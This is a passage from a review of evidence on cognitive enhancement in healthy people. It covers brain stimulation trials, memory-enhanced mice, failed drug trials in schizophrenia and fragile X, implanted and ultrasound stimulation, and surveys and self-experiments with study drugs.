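TMS readily affects neurons, so its results help test whether weak fields are the main obstacle. Lysianne Beynel and colleagues (2019) pooled 126 studies in which people received repeated pulses while performing a task. At 10 or 20 pulses a second, TMS reduced accuracy in every kind of task they considered, including attention, memory and language. Pulses at 1 or 5 a second had no reliable effect, and the researchers found no overall improvement at any frequency.

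A pulse makes many neurons fire together at a moment unrelated to what they are computing, so it usually disrupts the computation. Researchers use this disruption to find which regions a task depends on. Performance does improve in some experiments, for example when the pulses suppress a region that was interfering with the task. But the pooled result shows that a stronger field does not necessarily help more.

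Stimulating the brain before a task avoids the interruption and relies on changes in excitability that outlast the pulses. These changes can also impair performance. Cassandra Lowe and colleagues (2018) pooled trials of theta burst stimulation, which delivers pulses in rapid clusters, and found that the inhibitory version made people slightly worse at planning and self-control afterward.

The best-known positive result came from Jane Wang and colleagues (2014), who tested 16 volunteers. The hippocampus lies too deep for an ordinary TMS coil to reach, so they used brain scans to find a spot on the surface of each volunteer's parietal cortex that was strongly connected to it. After five daily sessions of stimulation at that spot, the volunteers were better at remembering which word went with which face, and the improvement was still there a day later. Joshua Hendrikse and colleagues (2020)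 tried a similar approach over several days and changed the connections between brain regions without improving memory.

### Targeting, repeated sessions and blinding

Better targeting may yet improve these results. Huang and colleagues' models predicted the recorded fields well, so experimenters could adjust the electrodes and current to give each person the same field in the same place. Choosing the right place and rhythm is harder. Krause and colleagues propose measuring a person's brain rhythms first and using a mathematical model to predict the response to stimulation. Ideally, a device would keep measuring the rhythms and adjusting the stimulation during the session. But a 2 mA current produces an electrical artifact of about a volt, while the brain waves of interest measure around 100 millionths of a volt. Even if a filter removed 99.9 percent of the artifact, the remainder would be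 several times larger than the brain waves.

Most trials in healthy people involve a single session, which may be too little to cause lasting changes in the connections between neurons. Clinical researchers usually stimulate patients repeatedly over days or weeks. Some of the tDCS studies that Santander and colleagues examined had as many as 20 sessions, but the number of sessions did not consistently predict the results. Those studies used many different tasks and targets, so a well-designed course of stimulation could still do better. To find out, researchers would need to follow people for months and test whether they had become better at problems they had not trained on.

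Blinding is a problem, and more sessions could make it worse because each one gives participants another chance to notice whether the stimulation is real. A typical sham delivers current for only about 30 seconds, on the theory that the tingling from real stimulation also fades. Robert Greinacher and colleagues (2019) tested this by repeatedly asking people during a session whether the current was on. Even at 1 mA, participants could tell real stimulation from the sham for much of the session. Their expectations could then affect their scores, and the tingling itself may keep them alert.

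Some of the positive results may therefore not be caused by current in the brain. As controls, Liu and colleagues recommend numbing the skin with an anesthetic or stimulating another part of the body to produce a similar sensation. Vöröslakos and colleagues applied 6 mA to the abdomen and did not see the changes in brain waves that they had seen with electrodes on the head. Trials of thinking ability seldom include such a control.

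## Whether stronger drugs and devices do better

Controlled trials in healthy volunteers use ordinary doses of approved drugs, or currents weak enough to bear through the skin, so stronger treatments might do far better. Researchers have tested stronger treatments on animals, whose genes they can alter for life, and on patients, whose illness justifies more risk. Some of these experiments produced large gains in memory, but only in animals or in people whose memory was poor. None showed that treatment enabled a healthy adult to solve harder problems.

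### Mice that learn faster

The most famous altered animals are the Doogie mice. Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues (1999) gave them extra copies of the gene for NR2B, one of the proteins that make up the NMDA receptor. The extra copies were active mainly in the forebrain, which includes the cortex and the hippocampus.

NMDA receptors sit on the receiving side of the connection between two neurons. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes them as coincidence detectors because they let calcium in only when two things happen together. The sending neuron must release glutamate, which binds to the receptor, and the receiving neuron must already be active, which drives out a magnesium ion that otherwise blocks the channel. The calcium starts a series of reactions that strengthen the connection, and most neuroscientists think this is one way the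 brain stores memories. Receptors with NR2B stay open longer than those with the protein that largely replaces it in adulthood, so the extra gene made an adult's receptors more like a young animal's.

Earlier experiments had shown that blocking NMDA receptors, or deleting an essential part of them in one area of the hippocampus, makes rodents worse at spatial learning. That left open whether more activity than normal would make them better. Tang and colleagues tried several tests:

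- **Recognizing objects.** A mouse explores two objects and later meets one of them beside a new one. If it remembers the old object, it spends more time on the new one. After an hour, Doogie mice and ordinary mice did equally well. After one day and three days the Doogie mice did better, and after a week their advantage was gone.
- **Learning fear.** The mice received a mild shock after hearing a tone. Doogie mice later froze more when they heard the tone or returned to the same chamber. They were also quicker to learn that the shocks had stopped.
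- **Finding a hidden platform.** A mouse swims in cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. Doogie mice learned its position in fewer sessions, but ordinary mice had caught up by the end of training.

Feng Wei and colleagues (2001) later found that the mice reacted more strongly to lasting pain from inflammation, though not to brief pain. This is the kind of hidden drawback the evolutionary argument predicts, but it is fairly small, and many people would accept it for a large gain in intelligence.

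The result has held up well. *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009) repeated it in rats, and *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2011) found better working memory in mice with extra NR2B. Altering other genes can also improve memory. *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription* describes memory gains in mice that make more of the enzymes CaMKIV or adenylyl cyclase 1, and in mice that make an inhibitor of a third enzyme, calcineurin. There is no agreed total, but dozens of genes have now been shown to improve learning or memory in mice when altered.

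Many of the changes on this list act on the same process, so combining a dozen of them might produce little more than the best one alone. The enzymes in that review all help to control either CREB, a protein that switches on other genes when a neuron has been active, or the genes that respond with it. Extra NR2B also increases CREB's activity.

### From mazes to reasoning

Mice and people have very similar NMDA receptors, so the Doogie experiments are good evidence that one molecular change can make a healthy young mammal learn faster. They count against any version of Algernon's law that rules this out. But laboratory mice are an odd test of the law because they live in bare cages, and ordinary mice learn better when they grow up with toys, tunnels and company. Some of the genetic gain may make up for learning ability lost to cage life.

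The experiments are much weaker evidence about reasoning. Each test measured how quickly a mouse formed an association or how long it kept one. In the water maze, the altered mice learned faster than the others but reached the same final level. A person with a similar change might learn vocabulary in half the time, and a scientist who learned that fast could know much more than their colleagues after twenty years. But better memory may not help a mathematician who is stuck on a proof, since they usually still remember the premises.

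No one can convert the gains in mice to IQ points, because no test of general intelligence has a common scale for mice and people. Laboratory mice of one strain are also nearly identical genetically, so a modest improvement can look enormous in standard deviations.

Klotho, a protein that the body makes less of as it ages, has been tested in monkeys, which are a closer model for humans. Castner, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Longevity factor klotho enhances cognition in aged nonhuman primates*, first confirmed that the monkey version of the protein improved thinking in mice, then injected it into elderly rhesus monkeys. A single low dose improved the monkeys' memory for at least two weeks. A high dose did not, which counts against the idea that stronger treatment works better and resembles the upside-down U that relates dopamine to working memory. Because the monkeys were old, klotho may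 have restored some of the memory they had lost to age, so young monkeys would be a better test of enhancement.

### Drugs for patients

Drug companies have tried to turn this biology into treatments. Boehringer Ingelheim developed iclepertin for the poor memory, attention and reasoning that often accompany schizophrenia. Like the Doogie gene, it acts on NMDA receptors. These receptors need glycine as well as glutamate, and iclepertin blocks the transporter that clears glycine away. In a trial with 509 patients, Wolfgang Fleischhacker and colleagues (2021) found that those on the more effective dose gained about 2 points more than those on placebo, on a battery of tests with a standard deviation of 10 points.

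Three larger trials did not reproduce this. Keefe, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy and safety of iclepertin for cognitive impairment associated with schizophrenia*, report on 1,835 patients in 41 countries who took either the drug or a placebo every day for 26 weeks. The difference between the groups was 0.127 points. On the IQ scale, that is

0.127 ÷ 10 × 15 = 0.19 points.

The top of the uncertainty range is 0.65, or about 1 IQ point. This study was far more precise than any of the trials in healthy people, and it lasted months instead of hours. Its result makes even a small average benefit very unlikely for these patients at this dose.

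Zatolmilast, a treatment for fragile X syndrome, has a similar history. Fragile X is an inherited condition in which a single silenced gene commonly causes intellectual disability. The drug slows the breakdown of cyclic AMP, the signaling molecule in neurons that adenylyl cyclase 1 produces and that the altered mice had more of. WMed's *Tetra Therapeutics Announces Positive Topline Results from Phase 2 Study of BPN14770*, which uses the drug's earlier name, describes a single-center trial in which 30 adults took the drug and a placebo at different times. Their thinking and behavior were better on the drug.

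In May 2026 the drug's owner, Shionogi (2026), announced that two later American trials had missed their main goals. Adults aged 18 to 45 did not improve significantly on the main cognitive measure, which covers vocabulary and reading. In the other trial, caregivers of patients aged 9 to 17 did not report significantly better language or daily functioning. Caregivers of the adults did report such improvements, but this was a secondary measure. FRAXA's *Shionogi Update on Zatolmilast Fragile X Clinical Trial Findings*, from a patients' foundation, presents this as a reason for some hope. Caution is sensible, because caregivers' hopes can affect their ratings. Meglio (2026) reports in *Advances in Fragile X Syndrome Therapeutics* that another fragile X drug, ZYN002, recently failed amid a strong placebo response. Shionogi is continuing an extension study of zatolmilast, but all the participants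 know they are taking the drug.

The implications of these failures for healthy people are unclear. In some ways, patients should be easier to help. Fragile X begins with one known gene, which gives chemists a target, and patients have much room to improve. A healthy brain has no such fault to correct. But if a disorder has shaped the brain since before birth, it may be too late to treat in adulthood, whereas a healthy adult's brain might still respond to a drug.

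Phenylketonuria is an inherited inability to break down one component of protein. A special diet prevents severe intellectual disability if it starts in the first weeks of life, but it reverses little of the damage in an adult who never had it as a child. The diet is among the most effective cognitive treatments known, yet it would do nothing for a child without the condition. Similarly, even if zatolmilast had worked, we would have learned little about whether extra cyclic AMP helps someone who already has enough. The failures of zatolmilast and iclepertin do weaken the case for expecting results in mice to carry over to human drugs.

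### Electrodes inside the brain

Implanted electrodes deliver current directly to the brain, bypassing the scalp and skull. Nobody implants them in healthy people to improve memory. But surgeons place them in some epilepsy patients for a week or so to find where seizures begin, and many of these patients agree to take part in experiments while they wait.

Suthana, Haneef and colleagues (2012), in *Memory Enhancement and Deep-Brain Stimulation of the Entorhinal Area*, asked patients to play a taxi driver in a virtual town and deliver passengers to six stores. The researchers stimulated the entorhinal area, the main gateway to the hippocampus, on trips to three of the stores. The patients later drove to all six with the current off. The distance they drove beyond the shortest route was 64 percent less for the stores they had learned during stimulation than for the other three. Stimulating the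 hippocampus itself made no difference.

The outcome was the length of a few short drives, and only six patients received entorhinal stimulation, so the effect size of 1.74 should not be read as the 26-point gain it would be on an IQ test. All six patients improved. If stimulation did nothing, the chance that all six would change in the same direction is 2 × (½)^6, or about 3 percent, so the result only just reached statistical significance.

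Four years later, other researchers found the opposite. In *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (2016), patients did worse on spatial and verbal tasks when they received current in the entorhinal region or the hippocampus during learning. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists many earlier experiments whose results also conflict. Most of those that directly stimulated the hippocampus impaired memory, while three that stimulated the fornix, a bundle of fibers leading out of it, improved memory.

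Small differences in electrode position may explain much of the conflict. In Suthana and colleagues' trial, each entorhinal electrode had at least one contact in a bundle of fibers that includes the main pathway into the hippocampus. The side of the brain may also matter. *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity* reports that stimulating the right entorhinal area increased the share of portraits patients remembered by 12 percentage points, while stimulating the left had no effect. But these explanations came after the results, and because each experiment had so few patients, some of the disagreement is probably due to chance.

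### Stimulation timed to lapses of memory

According to Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, Michael Kahana's group reported in 2017 that brain stimulation helped when a patient's memory was about to fail but impaired memory when it was working well. The group then built a closed-loop system, which records brain activity and uses it to time the stimulation.

The system first needs several sessions of brain recordings from each patient. The patient studies lists of 12 words, does arithmetic as a distraction and then recalls as many words as possible. A statistical model learns which patterns of brain activity tend to come before a forgotten word. In a later session, whenever the model puts the chance of remembering a word below one half, the system stimulates the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, for half a second. The predictions are rough. Given one word the patient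 will remember and one they will forget, the models correctly identified which was which about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

*Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) tested the system in 25 patients. Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex made patients 15 percent more likely, in relative terms, to recall a word, while stimulating other regions gave no benefit. These patients ordinarily recalled 26 percent of the words, or about 3.1 from a list of 12. If every word had benefited equally, they would have recalled about 3.6, a gain of half a word.

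Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues (2023), in *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, studied 47 patients, including 14 from earlier work. For 13 of the 47, a labeling error had scrambled the data that trained the model, so the system stimulated them at moments unrelated to their memory, which made them a useful control group. Recall rose by 10.4 percent with correct timing and fell by 3.4 percent with random timing, but the fall was well within chance, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The location of the stimulation made a clearer difference. Recall improved by 28 percent at the one-third of sites nearest to white matter, the fibers that connect distant regions, and by 1 or 2 percent at the other sites.

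In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026) analyzed 50 patients and found a gain of 12.4 percent with correct timing and essentially none with random timing. This supports the earlier trials less than an independent replication would, because the teams overlap and many of the patients are probably the same.

Patients who normally recalled less than 30 percent of the words improved by 21.5 percent, while the rest improved by 2.8 percent (uncertainty range roughly −4 to 10). Part of this difference could come from patients who did badly by chance on the lists without stimulation. But chance should have had the same effect in the patients stimulated at random times, and their starting memory had little relation to improvement. So the system probably does help people with poor memory more. Consistent with this,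 Omnia reports a 19 percent gain in eight patients with traumatic brain injury.

Two other groups tried more elaborate forms of timing:

- *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* describes 18 patients who received stimulation during deep sleep. The system timed the pulses to activity that it recorded near the hippocampus, and the patients retained more of what they had learned. Weak currents through the scalp have often failed at this task, so here a more direct and better-timed method does seem to have an advantage.
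- Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried to strengthen particular memories. They recorded individual neurons in the hippocampus while 14 patients looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, and worked out a pattern of firing for each category. They then played that pattern back through the electrodes while the patient looked at new pictures of the same kind. Memory changed significantly in 22 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and about a third of those changes were for the worse. Nearly all the improvement was in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

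Roeder and colleagues' method is the more ambitious because it supplies some of a memory's content instead of only making a region more responsive. They acknowledge that their patterns were not very accurate. More electrodes and better recordings could improve them, and hardware is advancing. *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss*, by Kahana and Rizzuto, describes a fully implantable 64-channel system, intended for patients with memory loss, that their company, Nia Therapeutics, has tested in sheep.

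### Reaching deep regions without surgery

Focused ultrasound could bring some of this precision to healthy people. A device outside the head sends sound waves through the skull that converge on one spot, where the pressure affects ion channels and cell membranes, changing how neurons fire. *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems*, whose authors include developers of the method, gives its resolution as a couple of millimeters in deep brain regions.

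In experiments with volunteers, ultrasound has had modest effects. Wynn Legon and colleagues (2014) aimed it at the part of the cortex that handles touch, and people became better at telling one point of contact on the skin from two. Joseph Sanguinetti and colleagues (2020) aimed it at the right prefrontal cortex and improved people's mood. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation enhances semantic memory*, Jung, Atkinson-Clement and colleagues (2026) report better semantic memory (memory for facts and the meanings of words), along with changes in brain structure and chemistry. These results suggest that ultrasound can improve specific functions, but a finer sense of touch or better access to word meanings is a much narrower gain than higher general intelligence.

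Researchers are still working out basics such as dose. *Dose-Escalation Study of Amygdalar Transcranial Focused Ultrasound in Healthy Volunteers* (Spivak, Bishay and colleagues, 2025) tested increasing doses of ultrasound on the amygdala, a deep brain region involved in emotion. Studies of patients often lack control groups. *Home-administered unfocused transcranial ultrasound in subjective cognitive decline and dementia* (Wahbeh, Cooley and colleagues, 2026) had no comparison group, so it could not separate any benefit of the device from the effects of practice or hope.

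Other ways of reaching deep regions from outside have been tested more, and the results give reason not to expect too much from depth alone. *Modulation of cognitive and motor functions by temporal interference stimulation* covers 15 studies of temporal interference, which crosses two high-frequency currents inside the head. Most of the 509 participants were healthy young adults. In two experiments that targeted the hippocampus, memory for face-name pairs improved by 0.21 and 0.09 SD, no more than with ordinary scalp stimulation. Targeting the motor cortex improved reaction time much more, by 0.67 and 0.89 SD, but those experiments had fewer than 30 people each.

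*A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network selectively improves episodic memory* (Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues, 2026) pooled experiments that, like Jane Wang's, used TMS to influence the hippocampus indirectly in healthy people and patients. The stimulation reliably improved memory for events but not other mental abilities. Precise targeting seems to have helped, but also to have confined the benefit to one ability. A device meant to raise general intelligence would need to reach many brain regions at once, or some process they share.

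Several companies are working on ultrasound all the same:

- Nudge is developing a system that uses brain scans to guide the beam. According to Contrary Research, which writes for investors, it is designed to alter deep circuits involved in illness.
- Merge Labs, whose founders include OpenAI's Sam Altman and researchers linked to Forest Neurotech, raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Neurotech Reports' *funding outlook for neurotech startups moves to extremes*.
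- Gestala, in China, is also pursuing ultrasound interfaces. Fox News, which covers both Gestala and Merge Labs, cites experts who think practical uses are still years away.

Merge Labs says it aims to restore lost abilities, support healthier brain states and connect people more closely with AI. The third aim falls under brain-computer interfaces, which might add to a person's abilities without improving the brain's own reasoning.

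### More power or better aim

Higher doses and more direct stimulation have not reliably brought larger gains. The low dose of klotho worked, but the high dose did not, and current delivered straight into the hippocampus has impaired memory more often than it has improved it. Better timing and placement of the current have helped more, but the closed-loop implants improved recall by only about half a word on a list of 12. In Repantis and colleagues' trial, methylphenidate raised healthy men's next-day recall of a word list by about 50%. The tests were too different, and that trial too small, for a proper comparison, but there is no sign that brain implants work better than drugs.

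The people who gained most from the implants had poor memories, as would be expected if stimulation mainly helps the brain recover from lapses. Someone whose brain is nearly always in a good state has few lapses to correct, and badly timed pulses could make them perform worse. Benson-Tilsen expected the same limit for TMS, that it could give people more good days but not improve their best ones.

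The critic is still right that nobody has given the strongest and most precise treatments to healthy, highly able adults and then tested their reasoning. Surgeons could not justify implanting electrodes for this purpose, but focused ultrasound can reach the same deep brain regions without an operation, which makes the experiment possible in principle for the first time. The results in animals and patients justify running it, but they give little reason to expect a gain of several standard deviations.

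## What users and self-experimenters report

Millions of people take ordinary smart drugs without a prescription, far more than any laboratory could test. Without placebos or random assignment, their experience can't reveal a small benefit, but a very large one should be hard to miss. Neither users' grades nor careful self-experiments show a large gain. Users often say that the drugs help them think, but they are poor judges of this.

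### How many people take them

The best recent figures come from the United States. In 2025, 3.9 percent of people aged 19 to 30 had used a stimulant medication nonmedically in the past year, according to the *Monitoring the Future Longitudinal Panel Study Annual Report* (Patrick, Miech and colleagues, 2026). The rate was about the same for college students (3.1 percent) as for others their age (3.2 percent). Among everyone aged 12 or older, 3.9 million people, or 1.3 percent, had misused a stimulant in the past year, according to the *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) from SAMHSA, the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health. Only 1.3 million had done so in the past month, so most users take the drugs occasionally. Some take them to stay awake at parties or lose weight rather than to think better.

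Surveys that ask specifically about studying give similar figures. *Outcome and process evaluation of a social norms approach intervention* reports that between 4 and 7 percent of students surveyed at two Flemish universities in 2022 and 2023 had used prescription stimulants nonmedically in the past year to improve their study performance. Supplements are more popular. *Investigating cognitive-enhancing supplement use among students at a Dutch life science university* found that 11.5 percent of 287 students had tried one.

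Published estimates of how many people use cognitive enhancers vary widely because researchers count different things. *The rising use of cognitive enhancement drugs and predictors of use* (Tully, Bridge and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys of British students with estimates from 0.5 to 48 percent, the higher of which includes caffeine. In the paper's own survey of 736 British students and university staff, the number using modafinil rose by 42 percent during the first year of the pandemic. The researchers recruited partly through social media and Reddit, which probably attracted people with an interest in drugs.

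There is less information about workers. The German health insurer DAK reported in 2015 that 6.7 percent of employees had at some time used prescription drugs to improve their performance or mood at work. A study covered by HealthDay (2025) found that about a quarter of American adults aged 18 to 64 who use prescription stimulants misuse them. Scientists are the most relevant group for anyone hoping to produce better scientists. In 2008 the journal Nature polled 1,400 of its readers, and one in five said they had taken drugs to improve their concentration or memory without a medical reason. Of those, 44 percent had taken modafinil. Readers chose whether to answer, so the true share of users was probably lower.

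### What a large effect would look like

Suppose that 4 percent of students regularly take a drug that raises their ability by 1 SD, and that they would otherwise be of average ability. Without the drug, 2.3 percent of students are at least 2 SDs above the mean. With it, 16 percent of users are, so users make up about 22 percent of all students at that level. Teachers would notice if a fifth of their best students were on the same pill. If the drug adds only 0.1 SD, which is roughly what the trials found for modafinil, users make up 5 percent of the top group instead of 4 percent, a difference nobody would notice.

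Real users don't fit this example well. Most don't take the drugs regularly, and they tend to start out with worse grades than other students. In *Nonmedical Use of Stimulants Is Associated With Riskier Sexual Practices*, a survey of students at one university, 20 percent of current users had a grade point average below 3.0 on a four-point scale, compared with 10 percent of students who had never used stimulants nonmedically. A drug could help these students a good deal even if few of them reached the top of the class.

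The trend in stimulant use is also evidence against large gains in intelligence. Patrick and colleagues found that nonmedical use among young adults fell from 7.2 percent in 2015 to 3.9 percent in 2025. Some of the fall could have other causes, such as more people getting the same drugs legally with an ADHD diagnosis. But competition for university places and jobs did not let up during that decade, and students who had gained 15 IQ points from stimulants would have had strong reasons to keep taking them.

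### Students who started and stopped

Comparing users with nonusers mostly shows what kind of student takes stimulants. It is more informative to follow the same students and see what happens to their grades when they start. Amelia Arria and colleagues did this with 898 students at a large American university, none of whom had an ADHD diagnosis. The Center on Young Adult Health and Development's *Do college students improve their grades by using prescription stimulants nonmedically?* (2017) summarizes the study, which divided the students by whether they had used stimulants in their second and third years:

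- 68.8 percent used them in neither year.
- 16.7 percent used them in both years.
- 8.7 percent, or about 78 students, started in the third year.
- 5.8 percent, or about 52 students, stopped after the second year.

After the researchers adjusted for sex and second-year grades, the change in GPA from one year to the next did not differ significantly between the groups. Students who never used stimulants improved slightly, while those who started using them did not. Grades did not fall significantly among students who stopped, although they should have if the drugs had been raising grades.

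The main weakness is that students don't start taking stimulants at random. HECAOD's *Do college students improve their grades by using prescription stimulants nonmedically* says the study can't rule out that students turn to stimulants because they are already falling behind, and that the drugs keep them from doing even worse. Users also skip more classes and drink more. Arria told Times Higher Education, in *‘Study drugs’ fail to help students boost grades*, that the lower grades are linked to marijuana and heavy drinking, which often accompany stimulant use. The Athena Forum (2015) describes the drugs as a way to make up for missed study time. If a student starts drinking heavily and taking Adderall in the same year, the harm from one could hide a benefit from the other. Adjusting for the previous year's grades doesn't solve this, because the drinking affects the current year's grades.

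The study was also too small to detect modest benefits. With 78 starters, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of about a third of an SD, measured against the spread in students' grade changes. Grades depend on more than intelligence, so even a 1-SD rise in g might have raised them by less than half an SD, not far above what the study could detect. The study also counted a student who took one pill all year as a user. The results make it unlikely that occasional stimulant use greatly improves a student's grades, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of a steady dose.

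### Why users think the drugs work

Users are more optimistic than their grades would suggest. *Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) stimulant medications as cognitive enhancers* describes a survey in which students who took ADHD medication illicitly were more likely than nonusers to say that it helps academic performance. Experience could have convinced them, or they could have taken the medication because they already believed it helped.

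Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012), in *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*, measured Adderall's effect on ability separately from participants' belief that it helped. They tested 46 healthy people aged 21 to 30 who had never taken stimulants. Each person took 20 milligrams of the drug in one session and an identical-looking placebo in another. They completed 13 measures of ability, including memory, self-control, creativity, intelligence and questions from standardized tests. The trial had a 95 percent chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation on any one measure.

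The drug did not improve performance on any measure for the group as a whole, but there were signs that it helped weaker participants on three tasks: recalling words, finding simple shapes hidden in complicated ones, and Raven's matrices. Ilieva and colleagues had measured everyone's ability in a separate session beforehand, so bad days on the placebo do not explain this pattern. But they looked for differences by ability and by genotype on all 13 measures, and the few they found could be due to chance.

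Participants nevertheless believed that the real capsule had improved their performance more than the placebo had. Amphetamine makes people feel energetic and confident, which may lead them to assume they are also thinking better. They may also recognize the drug by its physical effects and expect it to work. In a 1964 experiment cited by Ilieva and colleagues, people overestimated their scores on a calculus test after taking a placebo, and did so by significantly more after taking amphetamine.

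Online reviews add another bias, because people who are pleased with a product are more likely to write about it. In 2017 Mícheál de Barra compared Amazon reviews of cholesterol and weight-loss treatments with the results of clinical trials, and found that the reviewers reported much larger benefits than the trials did. Those reviewers could check their results with a scale or a blood test, but someone reviewing a nootropic has only an impression. Many people also take stimulants just before a deadline, when they would have worked harder anyway.

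### Blinded self-experiments

Self-experimenters can remove much of this bias. They fill identical capsules with the drug and a placebo, take one at random each day, record the results and find out which was which only at the end. The blogger Dynomight did this for 16 months with l-theanine, an amino acid in tea that many people take for anxiety, and reported no effect, as Gwern's *‘nootropic’ directory* records. Dynomight's stress fell about as much in the hour after the placebo as in the hour after theanine. People tend to take such a pill when they feel unusually stressed, and they would probably have felt better an hour later without it.

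Balázs Szigeti and colleagues (2021) extended the method to 191 people who were microdosing, or taking very small doses of psychedelics, which some people do to improve their thinking. The volunteers followed instructions for blinding themselves at home. Their well-being improved over several weeks, but by a similar amount whether they had taken the drug or the placebo.

A single person can detect a large effect quickly in this way. Suppose someone's score on a test varies from day to day by half as much as scores vary between people. If a drug adds 1 SD, about half a dozen days on the drug and half a dozen on placebo give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If it adds 0.1 SD, the experimenter needs almost 400 days of each. A hobbyist could therefore prove to a skeptic within a month that a pill adds 15 IQ points, but has little hope of confirming that modafinil adds 2.

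Practice makes it hard for self-experimenters to tell whether an intervention worked, because it raises IQ scores by about 6 points on the first retest alone. A commenter on *Increasing IQ by 10 points is possible*, a post discussed below, helped a friend build Quantified Mind, a website for testing how such experiments affect thinking. The commenter reports that on most tests, practice has a larger effect than any intervention until people have tens of hours of experience, and that the problem is worse for complicated tests like matrices than for simple reaction times. Self-experimenters should therefore practice until their scores level off before alternating between drug and placebo.

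Quantified Mind's users tried meditation, nootropics, music, exercise and particular nutrients. According to the same commenter, almost none of these significantly improved performance. The clear effects came from removing something harmful, such as tiredness, alcohol or caffeine withdrawal. The commenter also suspects that taking a test wakes people up, so a tired person performs near their best for ten minutes and then slumps again. If so, short tests miss some real benefits to a working day. They would still detect a rise in people's best performance, which is the kind of gain the strategists want.

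### Thirteen IQ points in two weeks

In 2024 a user called George3d6 claimed on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, to have gained 13 IQ points in 14 days. His post, *Increasing IQ is trivial*, describes a regimen that took about three hours a day and cost around $400. Among other things, he shone near-infrared light at his head, did upside-down and breathing exercises, had massages, practiced a Tibetan meditation, and took substances meant to increase blood flow in the brain. He combined many plausible treatments in the hope that a few would work.

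He took four tests before and after, including two versions of Raven's matrices. His average score rose by 8.5 points, or 12.6 without the verbal questions. A housemate of similar age and ability, who skipped the regimen but was offered money for each point gained, improved by 2 points, or 3.2 without the verbal questions. The difference on the nonverbal questions is therefore 9.4 points, not 13, and it comes from comparing two people.

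Commenters pointed out that he had used the same tests both times, and that one of them shows the correct answers to many questions afterward. He had also spent at least as long on the second attempt as on the first, while the housemate had spent the same time or less. Others complained that he would not publish the full method. He replied that it had to be adapted to each person and that most people would do it badly. One skeptic offered $100,000 for a procedure that convincingly raised their own g by 20 points.

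He then recruited three volunteers in San Francisco, one of whom dropped out. In his second post, *Increasing IQ by 10 points is possible*, the treated people gained an average of 11.1 points on the nonverbal questions, and seven untreated people gained 7.0. The difference is 4.1 points, so most of the apparent gain occurred without the regimen too. George argues that 4.1 points is a worst-case estimate, because he paid the untreated people for each point gained and had two of them retake the tests after only a day.

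The data are weaker than the averages suggest. George reports figures for three treated people although only two volunteers finished, and the third figure, 12.6, is exactly his own gain from the first experiment. His p-value for the difference between the groups is 0.04, but a standard t-test that assumes equal spread gives about 0.1 for the same numbers. On the verbal questions, the treated people lost an average of 3.7 points while the untreated gained 11.0. George takes this as a sign that the untreated people tried harder or remembered more, but it could equally mean that differences of this size between small groups are mostly noise.

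Independent replication has not settled the matter. George later wrote that 20 people had asked for the protocol but none had carried it out. He also had data on 17 people, six of whom had tried the regimen, and said the results looked good but he had lost track of the project.

His broader argument deserves a better test than he gave it. He thinks that large trials of half-hearted volunteers don't show what a few determined people could achieve with tailored treatment, just as average gym members reveal little about the limits of strength. The Quantified Mind commenter suggested a suitable experiment, in which about four dedicated people would go on and off the regimen for half a year, taking short tests throughout. Forecasters doubt that more dramatic gains are likely. On the prediction site Metaculus, in *Will it be possible to increase a healthy adult human's IQ*, they give a 5 percent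 chance that by 2050 any method will be able to add 2 SDs in under 30 days.

### People who stimulate their own brains

Home users of tDCS have had more than a decade to find a setting that works. In *Who Uses Direct-to-Consumer Brain Stimulation Products, and Why?* (2018), Anna Wexler surveyed 339 people who had bought devices. They were mostly well-off and highly educated. Most had used stimulation to improve their thinking, though many wanted to treat depression or another condition. About 40 percent had stopped, mainly because the stimulation did not seem to work.

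People who buy a device and use it on themselves have good reason to look for a benefit, so the high quit rate is evidence against a large, obvious effect. It is weaker evidence against a subtle one. Some users may have put the electrodes in the wrong place, and a person can't easily tell whether their attention has improved by a fifth of an SD.

### Could a few people benefit enormously?

Rare strong responders whom a drug trial could miss would barely affect grades or surveys either. The more people have tried a drug, the rarer such responders would have to be to escape notice altogether. SAMHSA estimates that 691,000 Americans misused a prescription stimulant for the first time in 2025. If one in a thousand of them gained 3 SDs, that year alone would have produced nearly 700 such people. Someone whose IQ rose from 110 to 155 whenever they took a pill would probably notice, as would their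 colleagues, and at least a few of the 700 would surely have tested the effect under controlled conditions. If the rate were one in a million, most years would produce no such person, and nobody might ever have connected the gain with the drug.

Far fewer people have tried the less common substances. Hobbyists take many compounds that researchers have hardly studied in healthy people, but perhaps only a few thousand people have tried some of them, usually in combination with others. The absence of reported large gains among these users is weak evidence against a large average effect and almost no evidence against a large effect in a few people. User reports provide no evidence about compounds that nobody has taken yet.

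## What studies of populations and genes show about large differences

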